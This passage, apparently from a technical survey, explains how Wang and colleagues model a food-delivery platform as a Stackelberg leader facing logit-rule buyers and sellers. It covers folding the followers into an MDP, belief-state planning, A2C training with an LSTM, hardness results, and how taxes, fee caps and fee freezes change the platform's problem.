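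Some real fees work in a similar way. Weyl mentions advertising that websites sell by the click and card fees charged per transaction. A referral rate also protects a restaurant, which pays nothing if no orders come but would still owe a subscription fee. Weyl thinks economists have exaggerated the coordination problem, at least for mature platforms that can adjust their prices, but concedes that this view is controversial. A regulator who freezes fees removes some of a platform's ability to make those adjustments.

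Other economists narrow the set of equilibria they consider. In *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025), users in both groups decide simultaneously, and there is only one *interior* equilibrium, meaning one in which every platform attracts some but not all of each group. This gives a clear prediction for established platforms, but it does not by itself rule out an outcome in which nobody joins a particular platform.

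Wang and colleagues instead have each participant respond to the last epoch's membership, so nobody has to predict what the others will do. That membership, the new fees and the friction determine a single probability of subscribing for each participant, and whether they subscribe is drawn at random. The simulation never has to solve for an equilibrium or choose between several, and because the rule is fixed, the platform can treat its users as part of its environment.

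The different outcomes can still occur, but which one occurs now depends on past membership. Weyl's example shows this if the stakes are ten times larger, so that a member gains up to 10 and pays 5, and everyone reconsiders every month using the logit rule without inertia. If 80 percent of each side subscribed last month, the estimated gain is 3, about 95 percent subscribe this month, and membership settles above 99 percent. If only 20 percent subscribed last month, the estimated gain is −3, about 5 percent subscribe, and membership falls below 1 percent. With the original stakes, the randomness in the logit rule outweighs the network effect, and membership drifts towards half from either starting point. Two lasting outcomes exist only when the stakes are more than four times those in Weyl's example.

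The starting point therefore matters, and Wang and colleagues choose one that favors the platform. Before the first epoch, they run a warm-up epoch with low friction and no fees, in which everyone with positive starting inertia joins. Under Ma's starting values, two in five buyers and sellers join on average. The simulated platform almost never has to attract its first member, so the results apply to established platforms and reveal little about how new ones get started.

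### What the rule assumes away

Participants cannot coordinate under this rule. Restaurants that would gain by leaving together, as in a boycott, never consider it, because each one assumes that all the others will stay. A collapse like the one in the hand-solved market takes several epochs here, since each participant reacts only to departures that have already happened. This gives the platform time to lower its fees.

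Estimates can also be wrong when several participants act at once. Suppose two sushi restaurants are off the platform, and each calculates that it would win the same 15 queries by joining. If both wake in the same epoch and join, they share those queries, and both may fail to cover the fee. They can correct the mistake an epoch later, but by then each has had one of the two bad epochs that the shutdown rule allows.

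Buyers and sellers also do not look ahead. They consider the current epoch's fee but not the next one, even though inertia makes them less likely to leave the longer they stay. A far-sighted restaurant might refuse a cheap first month because it expects the fee to rise once it is attached to the platform, but the restaurant in the model accepts whenever the estimate and the draw favour accepting.

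Finally, buyers do not learn about sellers, so the set of sellers each buyer knows never changes. A diner who discovers a restaurant through the platform and orders from it ten times still cannot phone it the following month. Wang and colleagues list this kind of learning among possible extensions. It could matter a good deal, since each new restaurant a diner found through the platform would gradually make that diner less dependent on the platform.

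## Folding the followers into the transition function

Buyers and sellers in Wang and colleagues' market do not consider the platform's later plans when they decide whether to subscribe. A modeller can therefore include all their decisions in the transition function, leaving the platform as the only decision-maker.

### Summing over the choices

Let $x$ be the state of the market at the start of an epoch and $a$ the leader's action, here the new fees. Each of the $n$ followers then makes a choice, and $j=(j_1,\dots,j_n)$ lists these choices. The follower model supplies the probability $\sigma_i(j_i\mid x,a)$ that follower $i$ chooses $j_i$. Once everyone has chosen, the market moves to state $x'$ with probability $P(x'\mid x,a,j)$. The leader needs the overall chance of reaching $x'$, which is a sum over all the joint choices:

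$$P^{\sigma}(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{j}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(j_i\mid x,a)\Big]\,P(x'\mid x,a,j).$$

The leader's reward needs the same averaging:

$$r^{\sigma}(x,a)=\sum_{j}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(j_i\mid x,a)\Big]\,r(x,a,j).$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues give a general version in which any group of players can follow fixed policies while the others remain free to choose their actions.

Suppose a market has two restaurants, one on the platform and one off it. At the current fee, the first stays with probability 0.9 and the second joins with probability 0.6. Both are on the platform next epoch with probability 0.54, only the first with probability 0.36, only the second with 0.06, and neither with 0.04. If friction will be high next epoch with probability 0.2 whatever the restaurants do, the next state has both restaurants on the platform and high friction with probability 0.54 × 0.2,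 or 0.108.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the followers choose independently given the state and the fees, as they do in Wang and colleagues' model. If restaurants could organise a boycott, the modeller would replace the product with a joint probability $\sigma(j\mid x,a)$, and the rest of the formula would stay the same.

With ten buyers and ten sellers the sum has more than a million terms, but a simulator doesn't have to compute it. It can sample one choice for each follower and then update the market, which produces each next state with exactly the probability in the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes the same method for a team of agents, where the new transition function samples everyone else's actions and passes them to the original one. In *Easy as ABCs* (2024), the simulation plays the other agents forward until the remaining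 agent has to move again. Between two of a platform's fee decisions, 20 participants may reconsider their subscriptions, and the buyers send 100 queries and decide what to do with each recommendation. All of this happens inside a single step of the platform's problem.

### Why the leader earns the same

Every leader policy earns the same in the original game as in the folded problem. To see why, take any policy $\pi$, which may depend on the whole history $h_k$ of what the leader has seen by epoch $k$. Suppose for now that the leader sees the state. In the game, a particular run of states, actions and follower choices has probability

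$$\rho(x_0)\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\Big[\prod_i\sigma_i(j_{k,i}\mid x_k,a_k)\Big]P(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,a_k,j_k),$$

where $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the starting state. Now sum over all the follower choices. The choices of epoch $k$ appear only in the factors for epoch $k$, so we can do the sum one epoch at a time, and each bracket together with the $P$ that follows it becomes $P^{\sigma}$. That leaves

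$$\rho(x_0)\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,P^{\sigma}(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,a_k),$$

which is the probability of the same states and actions in the folded problem. Given the state and the action, the average reward is $r^{\sigma}$ in both problems. The expected reward therefore agrees in every epoch, and so does the discounted total. Since $\pi$ could be any policy, a policy that is best in one problem is best in the other.

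If the leader sees only part of the state, the product gains one more factor per epoch, the probability of that epoch's observation, and the argument still works as long as that probability depends only on the state. It would fail if the leader could see a follower's choice that the next state did not record, because the leader's next action could then depend on that choice and the sum would no longer split by epoch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues rule this out by storing the leader's latest observation in the state. In Wang and colleagues' model, the state records everything the platform sees.

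Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes exact reductions, which preserve the value of every policy and the set of solutions, from resemblances between models. Treating other players as part of the environment is an exact reduction when their policies are frozen, but not when they are learning at the same time as the agent. For a platform, only the rule that governs the followers' behavior has to stay fixed. A restaurant that grows attached to an app behaves differently each month but follows the same rule, so its attachment can go into the state. If followers respond to the leader's whole policy, the model needs a much larger state, like the one constructed in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025).

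The formula also assumes that followers see the leader's action. They do see fees, but they can respond only to the general tendency of a secret matching rule. If the leader commits to probabilities, as in Conitzer's two-by-two game, the action $a$ in the folded problem has to be those probabilities, not the row drawn from them. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, study short-sighted followers who, in each state, play a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game that depends on the leader's probabilities in that state.

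When the followers have several equilibria, the transition function is undefined until the modeller picks one. Zhong and colleagues pick the one that is best for the leader. The logit rule avoids the need to choose.

### What the state has to remember

The derivation works only if the follower model and the market need nothing from the past beyond $x$. Anything the rules consult must therefore be in the state. Wang and colleagues include the fixed traits of buyers and sellers, such as their positions, budgets, costs and known sellers, and six items that change:

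| Item in the state | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Who subscribed last epoch | Participants assume everyone else will repeat last epoch's choice |
| Inertia levels | They set the bonus for sticking with the present choice |
| Last epoch's queries, the sellers on offer and the purchases | Buyers and sellers replay them to estimate what subscribing is worth |
| Which sellers have shut down | Closed sellers cannot trade |
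| Last epoch's fees | They help show which sellers have just made a loss |
| Current friction | It sets the value of ordering directly |

Suppose we drop inertia from this list, so that the state records only who is subscribed. Two members both estimate that subscribing is worth 1 less than staying out, and both reconsider. The one who has been a member for twelve epochs stays with probability 0.82, and the one who joined last epoch stays with probability 0.27, but the state cannot distinguish them. The platform could still estimate a single departure rate from its records, but that rate would depend on the fees it charged during the period they cover. After a year of low fees most members are long-standing, so the platform would estimate that a fee rise of this size drives away fewer than one in five of those who reconsider. Once the rise has turned over the membership, nearly three in four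 of the newest members leave when they reconsider.

Dropping last epoch's queries causes a similar problem. A buyer who gained 0.3 from the platform on each of ten queries estimates a total gain of 3 before the fee. If the queries had been further from the platform's sellers and the buyer had gained only 0.1 on each, the estimate would be 1. With a fee of 2 and no inertia, the buyer subscribes with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

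The record of losses matters because of the two-epoch shutdown rule. A seller who earns 0.30 per platform sale, pays a subscription fee of 2 and makes six sales ends the epoch with a loss of 0.20. If it also made a loss last epoch, it closes, and the platform loses its fees for good. If it made a profit last epoch, it survives. Cutting the fee to 1.60 would give the seller a profit of 0.20, which prevents a closure in the first case but only reduces the platform's revenue in the second. The list has no counter for losing epochs because last epoch's purchases and fees already show who made a loss. The state would need a counter if the threshold were three epochs, which Ma's general form of the rule allows.

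The list does not include time. Friction is 0.1 both before and after the shock, but only the pre-shock epochs are followed by a period when people need the platform more. Strictly, the state should include the epoch number or the stage of the shock. Leaving it out probably matters little, since the platform's neural network has a memory of past observations and can use it to tell the stages apart.

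When the platform chooses matches under fixed fees, Wang and colleagues define the state later in the epoch, after buyers and sellers have subscribed, and add the previous epoch's matching threshold to it. The platform picks its matching rule, the purchases take place, and the followers then decide whether to subscribe for the next epoch. The benefit of good matches therefore comes partly through the next round of subscriptions, and the reward for an epoch includes the subscription fees that follow it. Those fees arrive a month later but are not discounted, which overstates them by only about 1 percent at the discount factor of 0.99.

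### One seller and two fees

A market with a single seller is small enough to solve completely. In each epoch, the seller is on or off the platform, and the platform sets a high or low fee. At the end of the epoch, the seller uses that fee to decide whether to be on the platform in the next epoch. Even when the seller is off, the platform earns something from the rest of its business.

| Fee | Revenue if on | Revenue if off | Chance of being on next epoch, if on now | Chance of being on next epoch, if off now |
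|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

These chances fit a logit rule with inertia. At either fee, the seller's odds of being on the platform next epoch are 6 times as high if it is already on the platform. The discount factor is 0.9.

The value of a policy from each state is this epoch's revenue plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state. If the platform charges the high fee when the seller is on and the low fee when it is off, the two values satisfy

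$$V_{\text{on}}=10+0.9\,(0.4\,V_{\text{on}}+0.6\,V_{\text{off}}),$$
$$V_{\text{off}}=2+0.9\,(0.6\,V_{\text{on}}+0.4\,V_{\text{off}}).$$

Collecting terms gives $0.64V_{\text{on}}-0.54V_{\text{off}}=10$ and $-0.54V_{\text{on}}+0.64V_{\text{off}}=2$, and hence $V_{\text{on}}=63.4$ and $V_{\text{off}}=56.6$. The share of epochs $s$ that the seller spends on the platform in the long run satisfies $s=0.4s+0.6(1-s)$, so it is one half. The same steps give the other policies:

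| Policy | Value from "on" | Value from "off" | Share of epochs on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 48.2 | 38.6 | 14% |
| Always low | 55.1 | 49.6 | 86% |
| High when on, low when off | 63.4 | 56.6 | 50% |
| Low when on, high when off | 50.4 | 39.6 | 50% |

The third policy is the best in the table from either state. Changing its action for one epoch and then returning to it gives a lower value in both states. Charging the low fee once when the seller is on gives 62.4 instead of 63.4, and charging the high fee once when the seller is off gives 54.6 instead of 56.6. In a discounted problem of this kind, a policy that no such change improves is optimal, even among policies that randomize or use the whole history.

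The platform thus charges a high fee while the seller is a member and a low fee after it leaves, to bring it back. This keeps working because the seller reacts only to the latest fee. A seller who looked ahead would know that a high fee comes soon after rejoining.

The calculation assumes that the market never ends, but Wang and colleagues' simulation lasts twelve epochs. In the last epoch there is no later revenue to protect, so the high fee is better in both states. With two epochs left, the low fee is better when the seller is off, at 8.5 against 6.3. The best fee when the seller is off therefore depends on the number of epochs left, which is another reason to include that number in the state.

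Suppose a regulator caps the fee below the high level. The cap removes the first row of the fee table, so the platform can only charge the low fee. Starting with the seller on, the platform's value falls from 63.4 to 55.1, a loss of 13 percent, but the seller is on the platform 86 percent of the time instead of half. A fee freeze has the same effect as the cap if it comes while the platform is charging the low fee. If it comes while the platform is charging the high fee, the platform's value from "on" drops to 48.2, and the seller is on the platform only 14 percent of the time.

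The cap leaves the low-fee row as it was, because the seller's choice depends only on the state and the current fee. So neither a cap nor a tax requires a new follower model, which makes it easy to compare rules in a folded problem. A 20 percent tax on all the platform's revenue would multiply every value in the table by 0.8 and leave the best policy unchanged. A tax can change what the platform does only if it treats some revenue differently from the rest. But real sellers might behave differently if they knew the fee could never rise again, and the unchanged follower model would not capture this.

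### The best policy against a modelled response

A perfectly rational seller with a clear preference would never choose at random, so this seller's rule is not a best response. The platform has found its best policy against this rule, which is a weaker result than a standard Stackelberg equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it a *behavioral Stackelberg equilibrium*. In their definition, a *response oracle* assigns to each leader policy a probability distribution over the followers' policies, which need not form an equilibrium. The behavioral Stackelberg equilibrium is a leader policy that earns the most against the oracle's responses, together with the response to it. In Wang and colleagues' market, the oracle is especially simple because the followers use the same rule whatever the platform's policy.

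The textbook concept is the case of this definition in which the oracle returns best responses. A lemma in *Oracles & Followers* (2022) had already shown that when followers play an equilibrium of best responses, the leader earns the same if they become part of its environment. In *Actions Speak What You Want*, Chen, Wang and Yang (2023) study an intermediate case, the *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the follower chooses by a logit-like rule. A parameter $\eta$ sets how sharply the follower favours better options, and the follower becomes perfectly rational as $\eta$ goes to infinity. The sellers in the platform model are further from perfect rationality, because inertia can keep them on a platform they estimate to be worse.

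An error in the followers' response rule can lead the platform to choose the wrong policy. Suppose the platform assumes that an absent seller returns with probability 0.6 after a low fee, but the true probability is 0.2. The policy it computed as optimal, a high fee when the seller is on and a low fee when it is off, then earns 47.3 from "on" instead of the predicted 63.4. The best policy is actually the reverse, which is still worth 50.4 because it never uses the probability that was wrong. At the true probability, an absent seller returns too slowly after a low fee, so the platform does better by not driving it away.

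Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error that a wrong response model adds to the estimated value of a policy. If the leader earns between 0 and 1 in each of $H$ periods, the error is at most $H$ times the sum, over the periods, of the expected gap between the modelled and the true response. The gap is the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. For a follower with two options, an error of one percentage point gives a gap of 0.02, and over twelve periods the bound is 12 × 12 × 0.02, or about 2.9. An error of five points gives 14.4, which is more than the 12 the leader could earn. For a year of monthly fees, the bound is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate, though the actual error may be far smaller.

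A platform that is unsure which rule its sellers follow can include the rule in the state. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) does this for games with several players. The state contains the other players' policies and histories, and the planner keeps a probability for each combination. In the one-seller market, the platform might start with even odds on whether an absent seller returns after a low fee with probability 0.6 or 0.2. If one low fee fails to bring the seller back, the odds become two to one in favour of 0.2, and after a second failure they are four to one. A high fee would reveal nothing about the rule, because an absent seller then returns with probability 0.1 in either case, so the platform's choice of fee also affects what it can learn.

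## Finding the platform's policy when much is hidden

In the one-seller market, a platform unsure of its seller's rule had to track only one number, the odds on the two candidate rules. Far more is hidden from the platform in Wang and colleagues' full simulation. It sees the friction, its subscribers, their queries and whether they accept its recommendations, but not which sellers each buyer knows or what is traded outside the platform.

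The platform can learn some of this from refusals. Suppose three restaurants have just left the platform, and a subscriber sends a query that is 0.1 away from each of them and 0.2 away from the best remaining match. With friction at 0.1, a direct order is the better deal at these distances, so a buyer who knows any of the three and can afford it refuses the recommendation. If the buyer knows each restaurant with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance of knowing at least one is $1-0.8^3$, or 0.49. A purchase on the platform means the buyer knows none of the three that they could afford. A refusal raises the probability that the buyer knows a given one of them from 0.2 to 0.2/0.49, or 0.41.

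These refusals stop during a lockdown. At a friction of 0.9, a direct order is worth nothing, so the buyer accepts the recommendation either way. If the platform remembered only the latest month, then at the end of the lockdown it would see subscribers accepting its recommendations but could not tell which of them were about to go back to ordering directly. The refusals from before the lockdown would help it tell, because the sellers a buyer knows never change in this model. The best fee therefore depends on the whole history of observations and earlier fees.

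### Planning with beliefs

One can compress a long history into a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. After the platform takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule turns the belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(x')\;\propto\;O(o\mid x')\sum_x P^{\sigma}(x'\mid x,a)\,b(x).$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each next market state, taking the followers' responses into account. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning it keeps everything in the history that matters for the future. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that an optimal policy is a function of such a statistic. The platform can therefore treat its belief as the state of an ordinary MDP and solve it by dynamic programming, working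 backwards from the last epoch.

In the one-seller market this takes a few lines. Suppose two epochs remain and the seller is off the platform. Let $p$ be the probability that the seller is the responsive kind, who returns with probability 0.6 after a low fee, and not the kind who returns with probability 0.2. In the last epoch the platform will charge the high fee, which earns 10 if the seller is back and 3 if not. With a discount factor of 0.9, charging the high fee now is worth 6.33, and charging the low fee is worth

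$$2+0.9\,\big[3+7\,(0.2+0.4p)\big]=5.96+2.52p.$$

The low fee is better when $p$ is above 0.15. A platform that started with even odds and has seen two low fees fail has $p=0.2$, and should try a third. After three failures, $p$ is 0.11 and the platform should charge the high fee. In both cases the seller is off the platform and last month's fee was low, so the platform needs the longer history to tell them apart.

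The same method is infeasible for the full market. Each of ten buyers either knows or does not know each of ten sellers, which makes $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$. The platform's belief would need a probability for each pattern, even without accounting for inertia. Tracking each buyer separately would reduce this to 1,024 patterns per buyer, but the platform would still have to plan for every combination of ten such beliefs.

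### Searching for one month's fees

If the market lasts only one epoch, the platform chooses a buyer fee, a seller fee and a referral rate once. Wang and colleagues find these with *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for maximising a function that is slow to evaluate. It tries a few points, fits a statistical model of revenue to the results, and picks the next values to try where predicted revenue is high or very uncertain. Their search ran for 64 rounds of 50 iterations, with 10 initial points. They also used it to find the fees a platform would choose without a shock, which their fee freeze later imposes.

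The simulated platform can set each of its two subscription fees from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.2, which gives 51 levels, and its referral rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11. That makes 51 × 51 × 11 = 28,611 combinations for one month and about $3\times10^{53}$ schedules for twelve months. Even the best schedule would fall short, because it is fixed in advance and cannot react to what the platform observes during the year.

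### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by running it, recording what it earns and adjusting it. It needs only samples of what happens next, which the simulator supplies. Wang and colleagues use a standard method called *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which trains two neural networks at once. The *actor* gives a probability to each possible fee, and the *critic* predicts the platform's revenue for the rest of the year.

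Both networks take the same 282 numbers as input, including who is on the platform, each subscriber's sales and surplus, last month's fees, the friction, and tables showing how often the platform matched each buyer with each seller and how often they traded. This input is coarser than the list of individual queries in the formal definition of the problem. A table can record that a buyer refused four of six recommendations, but the inference about the three restaurants also requires knowing what the buyer had asked for. Ma's account of the same experiment also lists the subscribers' locations in the input, which would help, since a buyer's queries cluster around the buyer's location.

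The numbers then pass through a layer of 256 units and into a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) layer with 128 cells. An LSTM carries internal values from one epoch to the next. At each step, learned gates determine how much of the old values to keep, how much new input to add, and how much to pass on. Wang and colleagues intend these values to stand in for the belief by summarising which buyers have alternatives and how sensitive people are to fees. However, training rewards only revenue, so the values need not match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

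After another shared layer, the actor and the critic each have two layers of their own. The actor ends in a separate output for each fee, so it produces 51 + 51 + 11 = 113 probabilities, whereas a single output would need 28,611, one for each combination of fees. This matters because the 360,000 fee decisions in training (30,000 episodes of 12 epochs), spread evenly, would try each combination only about 13 times but each buyer fee about 7,000 times.

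Because the actor has separate outputs for the three fees, it draws them independently given the history. In the market solved by hand, charging buyers 27 and sellers 10 attracted two members, and charging buyers 11 and sellers 30 attracted three. An actor still trying out both plans will sometimes charge buyers 27 and sellers 30, and then nobody joins. Such failures can push training away from fees that work well in the right combination. Drawing the fees independently does not prevent the final policy from being optimal, because some optimal policy is deterministic.

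Training adjusts the networks to reduce two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=-\log\pi(a_k\mid o_k)\,\big(R_k-V(o_k)\big)-\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),\qquad \mathcal{L}_V=\big(R_k-V(o_k)\big)^2.$$

Here $R_k$ is the discounted revenue the platform collected from epoch $k$ onwards, $V(o_k)$ is the critic's prediction of it, and $R_k - V(o_k)$ is the *advantage*. Suppose the critic predicted 100 and the platform earned 120 after charging a certain fee. The first term of $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is then $-20\log\pi(a_k\mid o_k)$, and reducing it makes that fee more likely. If the platform had earned 80, the sign would flip and the fee would become less likely. The second loss makes the critic's predictions more accurate. Without the critic's prediction, the method would still work on average but learn slowly, because revenue is never negative. Every fee the platform tried would be made more likely, and good fees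 would be favored only because their probability was increased more.

The term $\mathcal{H}$ is the *entropy* of the actor's probabilities, which is largest when all fees are equally likely. Subtracting it from the loss discourages the actor from settling on one fee before it has tried the others. The weight $\beta$ is 0.01, so the entropy term lowers the loss by at most about 0.10, when all 28,611 combinations are equally likely.

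Because $R_k$ covers the rest of the year, a high fee in March that drives sellers away by June counts against the March decision. The discount factor is 0.99, so in the first month the platform values revenue from the twelfth month at about 90 percent of its full amount. Wang and colleagues tried various combinations of three learning rates, five batch sizes and three entropy weights, and kept the settings that earned the most.

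### Choosing matches when the fees are fixed

In the second decision problem, the fees are fixed and the platform chooses its matches. If it picked one of ten sellers for each of 100 queries, it would have up to $10^{100}$ possible plans a month. Wang and colleagues instead let the platform choose only a threshold and a rule at the start of each epoch, and these determine every match.

The *utility threshold* $\eta$ is the share of the best match's value that a recommended seller must offer. If the best seller for a query is worth 0.82 to the buyer and $\eta$ is 0.8, any seller worth at least 0.66 qualifies. A seller 0.2 away, worth 0.67, can get the order, but one 0.3 away, worth 0.55, cannot. In the market solved by hand, a threshold of 0.8 would let the platform divert exactly the queries it wanted to, where the weaker seller offered 0.90 against 1.10. A threshold of 0.9 would not let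 it divert any.

The rule picks among the sellers who qualify. The *profit-driven rule* gives the order to the seller who brings the platform the most revenue. All sellers pay the same referral rate, so this is the seller with the highest price. The *seller-aware rule* gives the order to the seller who has gained least from the platform so far that month. Both rules break ties in the buyer's favour.

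The algorithm in the paper's appendix differs from this description of the seller-aware rule. It starts each seller's account at minus the subscription fee and adds the profit from each recommended order, as if the buyer always accepted. If any qualifying sellers have not broken even, it picks the one *closest* to doing so. Otherwise it picks the one with the lowest surplus. Suppose one seller stands at −0.2 and another at −1.4, each order adds 0.3, and four suitable queries remain. Always helping the seller furthest behind would send all four orders to the second seller and leave both with a loss. The algorithm gives the first order to the first seller, who then makes a profit. Sellers close after two months without a profit, so this keeps more of them open when orders are scarce. The rule also requires the platform to know each seller's costs, which Wang and colleagues assume for simplicity.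 They suggest that a real platform could count sales instead.

Thresholds in steps of 0.1 give 11 levels, which would make 22 actions when combined with the two rules. At a threshold of 1, only the best match qualifies, so both rules coincide with the best-match rule and the platform has 21 distinct actions.

The reward for a month's matches includes the subscription fees that follow them. Under the frozen fees, a seller pays 2 to subscribe and a referral rate of 0.1, so a sale at a price of 0.5 brings the platform 0.05, and keeping one seller for another month is worth as much as 40 such sales. If each month's reward instead contained that month's own subscription income, the subscription income resulting from March's matches would appear in April's reward, mixed with the referral income from April's matches.

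### How hard the problem is

The restriction to 21 actions also avoids a search that is hard in general. *Disrupting Bipartite Trading Networks* (D'Amico-Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that chooses which buyers and sellers to introduce to each other and takes a fixed percentage of the resulting sales. Each buyer wants one item and each seller has one to sell. Some buyers already know some sellers, and competition sets the prices.

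Introducing buyers to more sellers can reduce revenue. Suppose buyer 1 values only seller 1's item, at 1. Buyer 2 values the items of sellers 1 and 2 at 2 each, and buyer 3 values those of sellers 2 and 3 at 3 each. No buyer knows any seller at first. If the platform introduces each buyer only to the seller with the same number, the items sell for 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. If it introduces each buyer to every seller whose item they value, each item sells for 1. Seller 3, for example, can no longer charge 3, because without that seller, buyer 3 would buy from seller 2 and buyer 2 from seller 1, leaving buyer 1 without an item and reducing total value by only 1. With ten buyers and sellers arranged in the same way, sales total 55 if each buyer meets one seller and 10 if the platform makes all the introductions.

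D'Amico-Wong and colleagues prove that finding the introductions with the highest revenue is *NP-hard*, even if each buyer knows at most two sellers and places the same value on every item they want. A fast method for every such market would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. They prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a market, where buyers represent clauses and sellers represent possible truth values. Revenue reaches a certain level only if the puzzle has a solution. When buyers may know any number of sellers, even getting arbitrarily close to the highest revenue is hard.

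The problem is hard because buyers and sellers who already know each other can trade outside the platform. Fast algorithms find the best introductions when no buyer knows any seller, and when each buyer knows at most one seller and values all items equally. For other markets, the guarantee is weaker. If introductions could raise welfare by $\Delta W$, the platform can quickly find some that earn at least a constant times $\Delta W/\log N$, where $N$ is the number of buyers or the number of sellers, whichever is smaller.

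Wang and colleagues cite three related hardness results. Papadimitriou and colleagues (2016) showed that a seller's revenue-maximising mechanism is NP-hard to find even with one buyer and two periods. Mladenov and colleagues (2020) showed that matching queries to sellers is hard even in a single period with no fees and everyone else's behaviour fixed. Papadimitriou, Vodrahalli and Yannakakis (2021) studied a designer who builds platforms for a user's different activities, and found that even approximating the best design within any finite ratio is NP-hard.

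None of these theorems directly covers the simulated market, because its prices are fixed and its buyers order repeatedly. The hardness results also describe how the required computation grows with the size of the market, so they do not rule out solving a market with ten buyers and ten sellers. However, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues assume that the platform knows every valuation and who is acquainted with whom. Ma lists partial information as a direction for further work.

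### Checking a trained policy

Training doesn't guarantee an optimal policy either. It improves a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small step improves. In the market solved by hand, a platform charging 27 and 10 earns 37, and any small change to either fee reduces its earnings, although charging 11 and 30 would earn 52. Once the actor has nearly stopped trying other fees, it may never find the better pair.

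A trained policy's average revenue in fresh test episodes is a lower bound on the best policy's average revenue, apart from sampling error. When revenue falls under a new regulation, the cause could therefore be the rule itself or worse training. Fee caps allow a partial check on training. A cap only removes options and leaves the follower model unchanged, so it cannot raise the best possible revenue. If a trained platform earns clearly more under a cap than without one, the training without the cap must have fallen short of the best policy.

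Another safeguard is to repeat the training with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues report averages over 100 test episodes from two trained models. Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the effect of chance in the market, but two models give little evidence of how much chance in training affects the results. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 30 seeds for its main comparisons.

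They also propose a test that would suit a platform. In a version of Battleship, they distinguish an agent that sees only whether its last shot hit, one that sees a full record of its shots, and one that also sees the ships. A good memory should bring the first agent up to the level of the second, but the third often performs better than any player without its view of the ships could. For a platform, the counterparts are last month's data, a complete record of everything it has seen, and the true state, including who knows whom. A simulator can supply all three. The gaps in performance would show how much worse the platform does because information is hidden, and how much of that loss its memory recovers.

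Such gaps are informative only if the agents being compared are otherwise alike. Across their benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that three methods with memory beat agents without it and fell short of agents with more information, as one would hope. But on several simulated robot tasks, networks with memory and partial data beat memoryless networks that saw the full state, so the type of network mattered more than the missing information.

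Work since 2022 has also turned to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a relative of A2C that limits how far each update can move the policy. Tao and colleagues pair PPO with recurrent networks and transformers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to train their leader, with a critic that receives information hidden from the leader.

A newer type of memory might make less difference. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of the memory at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. Over 18 benchmark tasks, a frozen linear recurrent unit scored 0.464 and a trained one 0.458. In a test of pure recall, the frozen version retained a single signal after 256 steps. The platform's memory has to span only twelve epochs, so memory length is unlikely to limit the policy.

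The amount of training is a more likely limit. Wang, He and Jin trained on each of those 18 tasks for 20 million steps, more than 50 times the simulated platform's 360,000 decisions. The steps are not equivalent, since each platform step includes 100 queries and up to 20 subscription decisions, and a year has only 12 steps. But the platform learns from one revenue figure per step, and that figure varies with the random choices of everyone in the market.

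## What taxes, fee caps and fee freezes do to the platform

Once a platform can be trained, a researcher can change a rule, retrain the platform and see which fees it chooses. Each kind of regulation changes a different part of the platform's planning problem, but the model of buyers and sellers stays the same.

A tax changes the reward. Let $B_k$ and $S_k$ be the numbers of subscribed buyers and sellers in epoch $k$, and $V_k$ the total price of the meals they trade through the platform. With tax rates $\tau_B$, $\tau_S$ and $\tau_R$ on the three kinds of income, the platform keeps

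$$r_k=(1-\tau_B)\,P_B B_k+(1-\tau_S)\,P_S S_k+(1-\tau_R)\,P_R V_k.$$

A fee cap limits the platform's actions without changing its reward function. The unregulated platform can choose from 28,611 combinations of fees. Capping the referral rate at 10 percent reduces this to 5,202, and also capping each subscription fee at 2 reduces it to 242. A fee freeze leaves one combination, so the platform can choose only its matches.

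Wang and colleagues tested seven regulations: four taxes, two sets of caps and one freeze. The platform always uses the best-match rule under the taxes and caps but chooses its matches under the freeze, so the freeze experiment changes both the regulation and how matches are made.

### The simulated year

Each episode lasts twelve epochs of 100 queries. Friction is 0.1 for at least the first three and the last three epochs. A shock raises it in between, to a peak that Wang and colleagues draw at random between 0.8 and 1. At a friction of 0.1, a buyer gains from a direct order whenever the seller is within 1.15 of the query, which covers nearly the whole square. At 0.9, the seller has to be within about 0.05, so direct trade almost stops.

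Wang and colleagues used three layouts of the market. In the *uniform* layout, buyers and sellers can be anywhere on the square. In the *core-and-niche* layout, most of them cluster around one point slightly on the cheap side, with a few outliers. The *two-core* layout has one cluster for cheaper food and another for more expensive food. The figures below come from the core-and-niche market, and they report the same pattern in the other two.

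### What happens without regulation

In one-month trials without a shock, a revenue-maximising platform raised total welfare at every tested level of friction and buyer knowledge. Its share of the gains grew as friction rose and as buyers knew fewer sellers, and at the extremes it took all of them.

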